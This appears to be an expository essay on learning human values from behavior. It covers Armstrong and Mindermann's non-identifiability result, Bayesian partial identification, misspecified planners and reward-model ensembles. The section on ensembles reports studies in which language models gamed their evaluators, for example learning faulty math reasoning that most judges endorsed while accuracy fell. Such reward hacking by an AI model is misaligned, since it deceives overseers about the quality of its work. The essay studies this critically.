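Armstrong and Mindermann prove Propositions 7 and 8 for a suitable programming language, but they only conjecture, in Conjecture 9, that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. If the conjecture were false, the true pair could even be the simplest of all, shorter than each degenerate pair by the length of the additional code. A 20-bit difference would give it starting odds of about a million to one over each of them, so Occam's razor would help considerably in finding the true pair.

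The conjecture is about "reasonable" pairs, which are those that agree with human judgments about when people are being rational. Nobody can yet define these pairs precisely, so Armstrong and Mindermann's arguments are mostly qualitative. They point out that a precise definition would probably solve the whole problem.

Their first argument is that human bias is very detailed. In one experiment on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong the effect is in each case and for each person. More generally, it implies a figure for how far the person falls short of their own reward in every state. The degenerate pairs imply only trivial figures. Under the indifferent and greedy pairs, the person loses nothing in any state, and under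 the anti-greedy pair, they lose the same amount at every step.

They also argue that a reasonable pair contains information that is not in the policy. In a 1984 study by Joan Miller, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. Slovic and Tversky presented people with the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles. The participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. The order of survey questions can also alter what people say about their own values. The choice of a single reasonable pair therefore depends partly on who makes it and in what circumstances.

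The last and weakest argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behavior to preferences without finding one. Physicists have not finished their search for the laws of nature either, and few people conclude from this that the laws are complicated.

Critics of the paper have found a gap in its reasoning. Everyone agrees that a reasonable pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the human policy, which is also complex. If the brain works by applying something like a planner to something like a reward, the shortest program for the policy might contain the true planner and the true reward as components. The degenerate pairs are built from that program, so they would contain the same components and be slightly longer than the true pair.

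Armstrong replies with an analogy to compressed files. A file that unpacks into a picture and a second, detailed picture must be larger than a file that unpacks into the first picture alone, provided that the two pictures are at least partly independent. The first picture stands for the policy, and the second for the map of the person's biases. The critics answer that this independence is what is in dispute. Armstrong accepts that there could be a simple way to compute the biases from the policy, but treats the failure to find one as evidence that none exists.

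The conjecture is still open, but the cultural evidence makes it hard to see how a preference for simplicity could succeed. Suppose an American and an Indian observer each produce a reasonable pair for the same person. Both pairs generate the same policy. At most one can be the pair inside the shortest program, and being short does not make it the one the person would endorse.

### Changing the language or the measure

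Program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes pages to write. Their propositions apply to languages they call *c-reasonable*, in which the constructions described above never add more than c bits. Ordinary languages should qualify with a small c, since the greedy planner is only a loop and the sign flip a pair of negations. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and defining a reasonable language in general is an old unsolved problem.

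This exception helps little. The designer of a language in which the true pair is short would have to know what the true pair looks like, or at least build in human concepts such as temptation and regret. The learner would then find the right reward because of what the designer put into the language rather than because of Occam's razor.

Other critics would keep the language and change the measure of simplicity. The greedy pair's planner has to run the person's whole policy once for every available action to see which one matches, so a measure that also counts running time might exclude that pair. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures, one that adds the running time to the program's length and one that adds the logarithm of the running time. The indifferent pair is unaffected because it runs the policy only once. The other two pairs also survive if the planner can read the reward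 function's source code, because it can then detect a reward of the form "1 for doing what π does" and simply run π.

Penalizing the complexity of only the planner or only the reward does not help either. The indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward, and the other two degenerate pairs have very simple planners. The indifferent planner also produces the same policy for every reward. If it accounts for the person's policy, the behavior gives no evidence about which reward is the true one, and the learner is left with whichever rewards it thought simplest before observing the person. This is why a preference for simple rewards fails even if, as a reader of Armstrong's post argued, the learner has no need to find the planner.

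Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that one could divide all situations into two groups by a simple rule, then use the indifferent pair in one group and the greedy pair in the other. This could split the complexity between the planner and the reward in any proportion, including equally.

A preference for simplicity can do more to identify the reward if someone fixes the planner in advance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes a method of this kind by Orseau and colleagues. It combines a *Solomonoff prior*, which favors goals that short programs can express, with a planner that takes the best action except for an occasional random one. The method estimates whether a system is an agent with a goal or "just a device". But because its planner allows only random errors, it would attribute a person's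 systematic biases to their reward, and so infer that the tempted person at the counter likes cake.

### Looking inside the head

Another objection is that the learner could study the brain as well as the behavior. Two brains might produce the same policy in different ways, and the difference might show what each person wants. Armstrong's post lets the learner observe the person's internal wiring, but only to work out the policy. The wiring holds more information than the policy, so the theorem alone does not answer the objection.

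Armstrong gives an example in which knowing an agent's entire program does not reveal what it wants. A simple agent keeps pressing the first of two buttons. If an outsider presses a third button, X, the agent switches to the second, and pressing X again switches it back. The agent does nothing else, except eventually shut down. Its program is consistent with three interpretations. The agent may want to press the first button, with X acting like forced brain surgery. It may want to press the second, with X freeing it from some constraint. Or X may change which button it enjoys.

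One commenter proposed that X is doing damage if pressing it lowers the agent's evolutionary fitness. This test would decide the case, but it assumes that people want what evolution selected for. Armstrong and Mindermann reject that assumption for humans, and anyone who uses contraception is a counterexample.

In other cases the inner workings do seem to help. An appendix to the paper describes Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, three kings and two tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and call because the odds favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and call because his confidence suggests that he has the tens. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call.

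If Alice were a computer program, her code might settle the question. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below 50%. But reading the code this way works only if a variable named "probability of winning" actually represents that probability. Variable names in a program are usually accurate, but neurons have no names, so someone who labels them has to decide what counts as a belief, a desire or an error.

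A learner could also watch Alice when she knows what Bob is holding. *Figuring out what Alice wants* discusses the point that, in practice, her motives do not stay hidden for long. If she folds whenever she knows she will lose, most people would conclude that she wants the money. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but add that people who reason this way are already making many assumptions about her. An Alice who wanted to lose and consistently did the opposite of what she wanted would also fold.

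The sign of a reward is especially hard to determine from a program's internal workings. Suppose a chess program scores each position and picks the move with the highest score. An observer who reads every stored number with its sign reversed will see the same circuits picking the move with the lowest score. We call the high numbers good because the program wins and we assume it is supposed to win.

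### Requiring people to be good at getting what they want

That assumption suggests a more promising way to repair the argument. The indifferent, anti-greedy and sign-flipped pairs all seem absurd because the person in them is either aimless or terrible at getting what they supposedly want. One commenter on Armstrong's post therefore proposed also requiring that the person's behavior serve the reward much better than random behavior would, and that the planner be quick to compute. Another pointed out that a single ordinary observation is evidence against the silliest rewards. If someone picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich when they could have stabbed themselves, they probably did not want to be stabbed.

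Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has developed the idea of competence into a mathematical definition. Her measure of *goal-directed intelligence* compares the complexity of a goal with the complexity of achieving it. A policy has intelligence of at least g if there are some goal and some beliefs about the environment for which the following holds:

complexity of any policy that does at least as well ≥ complexity of the goal + complexity of the beliefs + g

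Complexity here includes computing time and memory as well as program length. In chess, the rules and the aim of checkmate fit on a page, but any program that plays at grandmaster level needs a lot of code or computation. A grandmaster's policy therefore scores highly when winning is taken as its goal.

The definition excludes all four pairs in the table. The greedy pair's reward contains the policy, so the two are about equally complex and the difference in their complexity is close to zero. Every policy does equally well under the zero reward, so a trivial policy matches the person's performance. In the anti-greedy pair, the person does as badly as possible, and a trivial policy can match that too. The sign-flipped reward fails for a similar reason if the person is reasonably good at pursuing the true reward.

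Kosoy hoped to go further and show that sufficiently intelligent behavior has a well-defined goal. She conjectured, roughly, that if a highly intelligent policy scores well on two different goals, then acting on either would serve the other almost as well. A machine would then not need to know which goal was the true one, which would contradict the practical conclusion of Armstrong's result. She later wrote that her formal statement of the conjecture was probably false, though a different version might hold. Her more recent *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes a hypothesized protocol for learning a user's values and acting on them.

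Armstrong accepts that conditions like these remove the absurd examples. Someone who says that people have preferences and are neither always rational nor always anti-rational has ruled out the three degenerate pairs with a few bits of information. But Armstrong argues that many other rewards are simpler than the true one, and that excluding each takes more information, until the programmer has in effect written out the true reward by hand. The commenter who gave the kitchen knife example replied that a good test eliminates large numbers of harmful rewards at once. That is correct, and Armstrong's count of one bit for each reward seems too pessimistic. But neither has shown how many harmful rewards would survive a reasonable set of tests.

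A test of competence can give the wrong answer at the counter. The tempted person from the earlier table likes fruit more by 0.614 but takes cake 80% of the time. Compared with always taking fruit, they lose 0.49 per visit on average, while choosing at random would lose them only 0.31. A rule that people must do better than chance would reject the explanation that this person likes fruit more but is tempted by cake, which may well be the true one, and keep the ones in which the person likes cake.

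If the rule is applied to the person's life as a whole, it gives almost no guidance about the choice at the counter. People are fairly competent overall, and neither one weakness nor a reversed taste in desserts would affect the total much. The learner would have to choose between the two explanations by simplicity, which would probably favor the one without temptation because it has less to describe. A learner that relied on both competence and simplicity would tend to get the broad outline of a person's wants right but mistake many of their weaknesses for tastes.

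Another commenter raised the same difficulty on a larger scale, asking what a machine should conclude if people's actions, for reasons they do not understand, were making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. Under a strict competence rule, the machine would have to infer that people wanted that future.

### How people manage it

Armstrong argues in *Is my result wrong* that the theorem is compatible with the fact that people regularly work out what others want, and that the others often confirm it. Humans have roughly the same mental machinery for empathy, because evolution had little reason to build a different version for each person. Two observers who watch a third person therefore reach similar conclusions, and the third person, using the same machinery on themselves, agrees with them. All three infer preferences from behavior using assumptions they did not learn from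 the behavior, and their agreement shows that they share those assumptions. A being with different machinery could predict people just as well but attribute quite different wants to them.

A commenter replied that the same reasoning would prove that computers have no files. A physicist could predict everything a computer does without mentioning files, and there are countless ways to map the states of its circuits onto supposed files. In practice we say that the files are whatever appears in the file viewer, and ignore the alternatives. This is a good comparison, and it suggests that preferences may be no more mysterious than files. But someone still had to stipulate what counts as a file. Everyone accepts the same stipulation for files, whereas people agree about preferences in the knife and sandwich examples but start to disagree around the cake example.

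Armstrong thinks human empathy is a good guide to ordinary people in ordinary situations, but expects it to fail for very different beings or circumstances. Programmers also bring empathy into machine learning without noticing. Suppose they want to train a system to detect clickbait, which is roughly something that people are likely to click on but would not really want to see. This definition already separates a preference from a mistake. The programmers collect examples, label them and adjust the system until its results look right. They are supplying their own judgment of what readers want at every stage, although the work may feel like debugging.

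## Where the posterior goes when the bias is left uncertain

The programmers who build a clickbait detector use their own judgment about which clicks are mistakes. A learner without that guidance could instead assign probabilities to several planners and update them based on the person's choices. Many explanations fit those choices, but this non-identifiability alone does not make the learner grow confident in one of them, perhaps a wrong one, as it watches more choices.

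### Odds that never change

Take two of the earlier explanations for someone who chooses cake 80% of the time. In the first, H₁, the person likes cake more by 1.386 and feels no temptation. In the second, H₂, the person likes fruit more by 0.614 but feels a temptation of 2. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them as

P(H₁ | choices) / P(H₂ | choices) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(choices | H₁) / P(choices | H₂)]

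Both explanations give any record of choices the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is always 1. A learner that starts with odds of 3 to 1 on H₁ still has odds of 3 to 1 after observing a million choices.

The same data can be decisive against an explanation that makes different predictions. If a third explanation predicts that the person takes cake 70% of the time, 800 cakes in 1,000 choices shift the odds against it by a factor of about 150 billion.

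With odds of 3 to 1, the learner's posterior mean for d is 0.75 × 1.386 − 0.25 × 0.614, or about 0.89. It stocks cake, but still gives a 25% probability that each serving leaves the person 0.614 worse off. This learner may be wrong, but it is not overconfident. A learner can become overconfident by assuming the wrong planner, but it can also become overconfident, or look as if it has, when the truth is among its hypotheses.

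### What the data settle and what the prior settles

Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, pointed out that a Bayesian can always analyze a non-identified model if the prior's probabilities sum to one, but that for some quantities the posterior will be identical to the prior because the data are uninformative about them.

The usual approach is to divide the unknowns into a part φ that determines the probability of the data and a remainder λ that makes no further difference to it. Then

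P(φ, λ | data) = P(φ | data) × P(λ | φ)

The second factor comes entirely from the prior. As data accumulate, the first factor concentrates on the true φ, and the posterior on λ approaches the prior on λ given that φ. At the counter, with b fixed at 1, φ is the sum d + t, and λ is how that sum divides into liking and temptation.

*Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) derives the large-sample form of the posterior for models that divide in this way. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (Jiang, 2018) extends the result to models with no obvious division, and to cases where the analyst knows only some facts about averages and not the full probability of the data. In the limit, the posterior puts no probability outside the identified set and depends on the prior inside it.

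One of Jiang's examples is rounded data. Suppose an instrument drops everything after the decimal point, and the recorded values average 3.2. The true average must then lie between 3.2 and 4.2. More readings make these limits more precise, but they don't help locate the true average within the interval. A learner with a flat prior ends up with a flat posterior over the interval.

Jiang's theorem has several conditions, which in plain words are roughly these:

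- Before the prior comes in, averaging over the other unknowns leaves the data favoring no value of the quantity of interest.
- If someone fixed the quantity of interest, the data would determine the other unknowns in the usual way, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows.
- The prior gives the identified set some probability, varies smoothly, and does not pile up on the set's edge.

The counter meets these conditions if the learner's priors for d and t are ordinary bell curves, but not if the learner is certain from the start that t = 0. In that case, the choices determine d only because the learner has ruled out every other value of t. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, call this kind of identification artificial. For models of discrete choices like those at the counter, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified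 Discrete Response Models* (2026) gives conditions under which the posterior settles on the correct identified set.

Suppose the learner's priors for d and t are independent bell curves, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the person takes cake 80% of the time, the learner's beliefs develop approximately as follows:

| Choices watched | Standard deviation of the predicted share of cake | Standard deviation of d | Probability that the person prefers cake |
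|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 percentage points | 1.00 | 50% |
| 100 | 4 percentage points | 0.72 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 percentage points | 0.71 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 percentage points | 0.71 | 84% |

The learner does learn something about the reward. The choices show a pull of 1.386 toward cake, and because the prior treats liking and temptation alike, the learner attributes half of the pull to each. Nearly all of this learning happens in the first hundred choices. After that, the learner measures the sum of liking and temptation more precisely but learns almost nothing about how much each contributes.

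The example also shows that the posterior for d can differ from the prior with the impossible values removed. Every value of d is possible here, yet the learner's belief moves from 50% to 84%. Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, measured how useful such movement is in a model of a clinical trial. Some patients never take the treatment, so the data cannot show how it would have affected them, and the average effect is known only to lie in an interval. Updating the prior properly on the interval typically made the probability density at the true effect about 15% higher than cutting the prior down to the interval did. Using the rest of the data as well added only another 2.4%.

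These gains depend on the true situations occurring as often as the prior implies. Liao and Simoni (2013), in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, note that the prior affects which areas inside the identified set count as more likely, but not the set's boundary. In an ordinary statistical problem, more data reduce the influence of a poor prior, but here its influence inside the set is permanent.

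### When the prior has already decided

Now suppose the learner expects temptation to be weaker and gives t a standard deviation of 0.5, with everything else the same. With unlimited data, its posterior for d has a mean of 1.11 and a standard deviation of 0.45. This learner is more than 99% sure that the person prefers cake, although it has watched the same choices as the learner that was 84% sure.

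The more confident learner gives a 95% probability to d being between 0.23 and 1.99. If the person is really the tempted fruit lover, with d = −0.614, this interval misses the true value, and more data won't change that. The less confident learner's interval runs from −0.69 to 2.08 and includes it. In *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models* (2011), Gustafson shows that, in general, the chance that the interval contains the truth in a given situation tends to either 0% or 100% as data accumulate. The 95% is the average of this chance over all the situations the prior allows, weighted by their prior probability.

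Gustafson also proves that, whatever share of cake the learner observes, the interval misses the true value in 5% of the cases possible under the prior given that share. The learner therefore can't tell from the share whether its prior is sound, even if the share is a surprising 99% rather than an ordinary-looking 80%.

A standard deviation of 0.5 is a fairly mild opinion about temptation. The simplicity prior of the previous section is far more lopsided.

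A flat prior does not avoid the problem either. Liao and Jiang (2010) observe in *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* that with several unknowns, a flat prior can still produce an uneven posterior for one of them because of the shape of the identified set. Suppose the learner thinks that liking, temptation and habit each contribute between 0 and 2 to the pull toward cake, and that all combinations are equally likely. Once it knows that the three add up to 1.386, it gives only a 25% probability that liking makes up more than half of the total. Each further bias on the list halves this probability. With ten possible biases it is about 0.1%, so the learner is almost certain that liking plays a minor part, only because its programmer listed many biases. Spreading the prior evenly over all real numbers does not help. Infinitely many pairs of d and t add up to 1.386, and equal weights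 on all of them cannot sum to one. This is an example of the problem with such priors that Poirier warns about.

### Certainty about behavior

In the table above, the learner's uncertainty about d stays at 0.71 even as its predictions become almost perfect. After a million choices, it knows the person's rate of choosing cake to within a small fraction of a percentage point. Someone who judged it only by its predictions would think it had almost nothing left to learn.

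A learner with odds of 3 to 1 between H₁ and H₂ has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about which is true, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. It also has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether the person will take cake next time. All of the 0.72 bits come from randomness in the person's choices, because both hypotheses give cake a probability of exactly 80%. Seeing the next choice would therefore remove none of the 0.81 bits. Some measures of a learner's uncertainty count only how much its hypotheses' predictions of the next observation differ, and these measures would be zero here.

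Testing the learner on new choices from the same counter would not reveal the problem, because H₁ and H₂ would predict those choices equally well, even though they call for stocking different things.

### Approximations that keep one explanation

So far the learner has calculated its posterior exactly. This is usually impossible for a large model, and common shortcuts can remove the uncertainty that exact updating would preserve.

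The simplest shortcut is to keep only the single best estimate. With odds of 3 to 1, the learner keeps H₁ and ignores the 25% on H₂. If the learner instead ignores its prior and looks for the values that fit best, it finds infinitely many pairs of d and t that fit equally well. One way to search is to start with a guess and repeatedly adjust d and t in small steps that make the observed choices more probable. The probability depends only on the sum of d and t, so each step changes both by the same amount. If the learner starts from d = 0 and t = 0, it finishes with both at 0.69 and stocks cake. If it starts from d = 0 and t = 2, it finishes with d at −0.31 and t at 1.69 and stocks fruit. The starting point therefore acts as a prior, even if nobody intended it as one.

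Starting points also matter in practice. A *reward model* learns from people's judgments to score a language model's responses, and developers usually build it from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers asked questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and compared the scores for every possible one-word answer. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based ones to words about love and relationships. The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical preference data and found the same difference, which was surprisingly durable. Unlike in the counter example, a large enough dataset might remove it,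 but with the data developers have, the starting point still affects what the model rewards.

*Variational methods* keep some uncertainty by replacing the exact posterior with the closest distribution of a simpler form. One common version treats the unknowns as independent. This is a serious mistake at the counter, because the choices imply that if d is higher, t must be lower. An approximation that ignores this can keep d + t accurate only by making both d and t very precise. With the priors from the table, its standard deviation for d is 0.24 after 100 choices and 0.025 after 10,000, when the exact figure is still about 0.71. The learner's estimate of d is 0.69, so after 10,000 choices the approximation puts a preference for fruit about 28 standard deviations away, while the exact posterior gives it a probability of 16%.

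Approximating the posterior with a single bell curve can also make the learner drop one of two separate explanations. Suppose the exact posterior has two narrow peaks, with 75% of the probability around H₁ and 25% around H₂. The usual measure of closeness heavily penalizes an approximation for putting probability where the posterior has almost none. A curve wide enough to cover both peaks would put most of its probability in the gap between them, while a curve that matches only the larger peak has a penalty of ln(1/0.75), or about 0.29. The best fit is therefore the narrow curve, and the learner becomes certain of H₁.

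### Ensembles that agree

Developers often estimate uncertainty with an *ensemble*, a group of models trained separately for the same task. They treat a case as uncertain if the members disagree about it, which works only if the members can make different mistakes.

If five learners at the counter each watch a different 1,000 choices and assume that the person feels no temptation, their estimates of d will cluster around 1.39, with a standard deviation of about 0.08, and all five will recommend cake. They agree because they share that assumption, and they would agree just as closely if the person were the tempted fruit lover.

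Reward models often make the same assumption. For two of three tasks, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) trained reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. This is the formula for the counter with b = 1 and t = 0. For each task and each of three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in the random choices made during training. The models were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data, but they often disagreed about the new responses a language model produces when it is optimized to score highly.

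In one test on summaries, responses chosen for their highest average score from five reward models with different pretraining beat the original language model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the five models shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a typical single reward model. But Eisenstein and colleagues also found five undesirable habits that every model in the ensemble rewarded. Training a chat assistant against the ensemble raised the share of answers containing lists to about 50%, although lists appeared in only about 8% of both the responses people had preferred and those they had rejected. Summaries became twice as long.

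The two habits probably have different causes. The human judges did not prefer lists, so the reward models seem to have generalized badly in the same direction. People did prefer slightly longer summaries, which is closer to the cake problem. They may have valued the extra content or merely been swayed by length, and a model with no term for such a bias has to treat the whole preference as reward.

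Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the border between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, and that some other popular methods may fail in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure with a different kind of evaluator, in which several models judged a language model's solutions to grade-school math problems during training. Accuracy improved at first, but later it fell while the reward from the judges kept rising, because the model had found styles of faulty reasoning that most of the judges endorsed.

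In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimity among the nine was therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges would be.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement misses these cases. Suppose each of J judges makes an error with two independent parts, c, which all of them share, and u, which is particular to that judge. Then

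variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = [(J − 1)/J] × Var(u)

Adding judges reduces the effect of u but not of c, which does not appear in the formula for disagreement. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can identify the shared error. The scores contain quality plus shared error, so they would all be the same if the true quality of every response were higher by some amount and the shared error lower by the same amount. The person's choices contain liking plus temptation in the same way.

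In their own test, Afrin and Shihab used judges to pick one of 32 candidate answers to each of 120 math problems. Panels of five picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than single judges did. Even so, choosing by the average score of all five judges gave a correct answer on only 10% of the problems, while about 37% had a correct candidate. The small language model that wrote the candidates was rarely right, so these figures may not hold for stronger systems.

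Measuring a shared error requires an outside standard of quality, such as the answer key to a math problem, which preferences usually lack. When Afrin and Shihab tried two outside judges from different model families as a substitute, the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

An ensemble could represent the uncertainty at the counter if its members assumed different amounts of temptation. Some would recommend cake and others fruit, no matter how many choices they were trained on. But someone would have to decide which amounts to include and how to weight them, and those decisions would again act as a prior.

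## Where the posterior goes when the assumed planner is wrong

An ensemble whose members assumed different amounts of temptation would stay uncertain about the person at the counter. Most learners instead fix one planner in advance, usually Boltzmann rationality with no other bias, and infer only the reward. At the counter, this means setting b = 1 and t = 0, so the equation b(d + t) = 1.386 has a single solution for d. The reward becomes identifiable, but only because the learner attributes the whole pull toward cake to liking. If part of that pull is temptation, more data will make the learner more confident in the wrong value of d.

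### Measuring how badly a reward predicts

Under a fixed planner, each reward predicts how often the person will take each action. The usual measure of how far such a prediction is from the truth is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. If the person really takes action a with probability p(a), and reward R predicts probability p_R(a), then

K(R) = sum over all actions of p(a) × ln[p(a) / p_R(a)]

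The divergence is zero if the prediction is perfect and positive otherwise. It is infinite if R rules out something the person sometimes does.

When a person takes cake 80% of the time and a learner assumes b = 1 and t = 0, K is 0 at d = 1.386. K rises to 0.19 at d = 0, which predicts an even split, and to 0.42 at d = −0.614, which predicts cake 35% of the time. If the person is the tempted fruit lover, −0.614 is the true value of d, but it predicts their behavior badly under the wrong planner.

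### Why the posterior concentrates

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens to a posterior when no hypothesis under consideration is true. He showed that, under certain conditions, the data eventually confine it to a particular set of hypotheses. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, give a proof that runs roughly as follows when the learner only watches:

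1. For each reward R, take the average over the n observed choices of ln[p(a) / p_R(a)], and call it L(R). The probability of the data under R is then their true probability times e^(−nL(R)).
2. The true probability of the data is the same for every R, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule. The posterior on R is proportional to the prior on R times e^(−nL(R)).
3. By the law of large numbers, L(R) approaches K(R) as n grows.
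4. The odds between two rewards are therefore approximately the prior odds times e^(n[K(R₂) − K(R₁)]). If R₁ has even a slightly smaller divergence, its advantage grows exponentially.
5. To cover a whole range of rewards, pick a small number ε. The rewards whose divergence is at least ε above the minimum have a combined weight of at most about e^(−nε). Those within ε/2 of the minimum have at least their prior probability times e^(−nε/2). The ratio of the first weight to the second shrinks to zero, however small ε is.

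The posterior therefore concentrates on the reward with the smallest KL divergence, called the *pseudo-true reward*. This holds whether or not that reward is close to the true one.

An earlier example followed this rule. The learner considered only d = 1 and d = −1, assumed no temptation, and reached odds of e⁶ for cake after ten choices. The divergences of the two values are 0.013 and 0.613, so the odds grow by a factor of e^0.6 per choice on average, or e⁶ over ten choices. The learner still becomes certain of d = 1, even though neither value predicts exactly 80%.

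Learners that keep only the best-fitting reward, the maximum-likelihood estimate, also approach the point of smallest divergence. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) notes that many popular algorithms work this way, and derives bounds on the error caused by a wrong human model.

### The conditions

The argument needs several assumptions, which in plain words are roughly these:

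- The choices are independent draws from one stable policy.
- The prior gives some probability to rewards that predict almost as well as the best one.
- The best-fitting reward does not rule out anything the person does.
- The candidate rewards are not so varied that some of them can always fit the noise in the sample.
- One reward fits better than all the others.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, state the requirements on the prior and on the variety of candidates as precise conditions, which also determine how fast the posterior concentrates. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show by example that the usual condition on the prior is not enough alone. The counter is an easy case because it belongs to the exponential models, a standard class that Berk (1970), in *Consistency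 a Posteriori*, found to be well behaved under mild assumptions.

If several hypotheses tie for the best fit, the posterior may never settle. Berk gives an example in which it does not converge to any distribution over them. Something similar happens at the counter if the learner considers only d = 1 and d = −1 but the person takes each dessert half the time. The logarithm of the odds then moves up or down by 1 at random with each choice. After 10,000 choices, it is typically around 100 or −100. The learner is then practically certain of one hypothesis, but if it watches long enough, it will become just as certain of the other. In the earlier tie between liking and temptation, by contrast, the odds never moved.

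### Eight standard deviations from the truth

Suppose the person is the tempted fruit lover, with d = −0.614 and t = 2, and the learner assumes t = 0 and b = 1. The posterior centers on d = 1.386. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that a posterior under a wrong model usually approaches a bell curve, whose width depends on how sharply the KL divergence rises around its minimum. At the counter, the relevant curvature is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the standard deviation of d is

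1 / √(0.16n) = 2.5 / √n

Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proves the bell-curve limit under simpler conditions, which the formula for the counter satisfies.

After 100 choices, the standard deviation is 0.25. The true value of d is 2 below the center, or eight standard deviations away. The table assumes that the learner starts with a flat prior on d and sees exactly 80% cake:

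| Choices watched | Standard deviation of d | Distance from the true d, in standard deviations | Probability that the person prefers fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 2.5 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 8 | 2 in 10 billion |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 25 | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁶ |

After a million choices, the learner in the previous section that was unsure about temptation assigned a 16% probability to the person preferring fruit. After only 100 choices, the learner with a fixed planner is far more certain that the person prefers cake, when in fact they prefer fruit. It stocks cake, expecting each serving to make the person better off by 1.386, but each serving makes them worse off by 0.614.

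The standard deviation is accurate for d + t. The mistake is in applying it to d.

Other misspecified models also produce posteriors of the wrong width. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a learner that estimates an average but assumes the wrong amount of variation in the data. If the real standard deviation is twice the assumed one, a 95% interval contains even the pseudo-true value only 67% of the time.

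### When the wrong planner does no harm

A wrong model can still lead to the right answer. Kleijn and van der Vaart's earlier paper shows that a learner fitting a curve to noisy data can find the right curve even if it wrongly assumes that the errors are bell-shaped. At the counter, a learner that is wrong only about b misestimates the scale of d but still stocks the right dessert.

Skalse and Abate work out which errors are harmless in this way. In their analysis, the learner settles on a reward that would make the assumed planner behave as the real planner does under the true reward. If the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality, this reward is guaranteed to have the right optimal policies only if the person, whatever they want, takes the best action in each state more often than any other. This condition fails whenever temptation outweighs a liking for fruit. To guarantee that the learned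 reward ranks all policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about the consistency parameter b.

Many ordinary biases make people take a worse action most of the time. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person in a simulated grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. The person looks at most four steps ahead, so they see only the bottom reward and go to it. A Boltzmann-rational person would do this only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that it is not much smaller. In the paper's experiments on random environments and a simulated car, inference was much worse when the learner assumed the wrong planner than when it knew about the biases.

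### Why a test of fit gives no warning

The learner's model predicts new choices from the same counter exactly as well as the true model does, so those choices cannot reveal that the assumed planner is wrong. A test that rejects a correct model 5% of the time will also reject this one 5% of the time. The model is not statistically misspecified, because one of its hypotheses describes the data perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes *behavioral* misspecification, where the assumed decision process did not produce the behavior, from *statistical* misspecification, where the model cannot represent the behavior at all.

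The problem is not special to a single choice between two desserts. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that any policy that gives every action some probability is exactly what a maximum-causal-entropy planner would produce for some reward. To construct such a reward, take the person's policy π, choose any number v(s) for each state, and set

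R(s, a) = α ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v in the next state)

Adding the discounted future value to this reward cancels the last term, so the soft Q-value of each action is Q(s, a) = α ln π(a | s) + v(s). The planner chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). Since v(s) is the same for every action in the state, it drops out, leaving π(a | s). The probabilities in π sum to one, so v(s) is also the correct soft value of the state.

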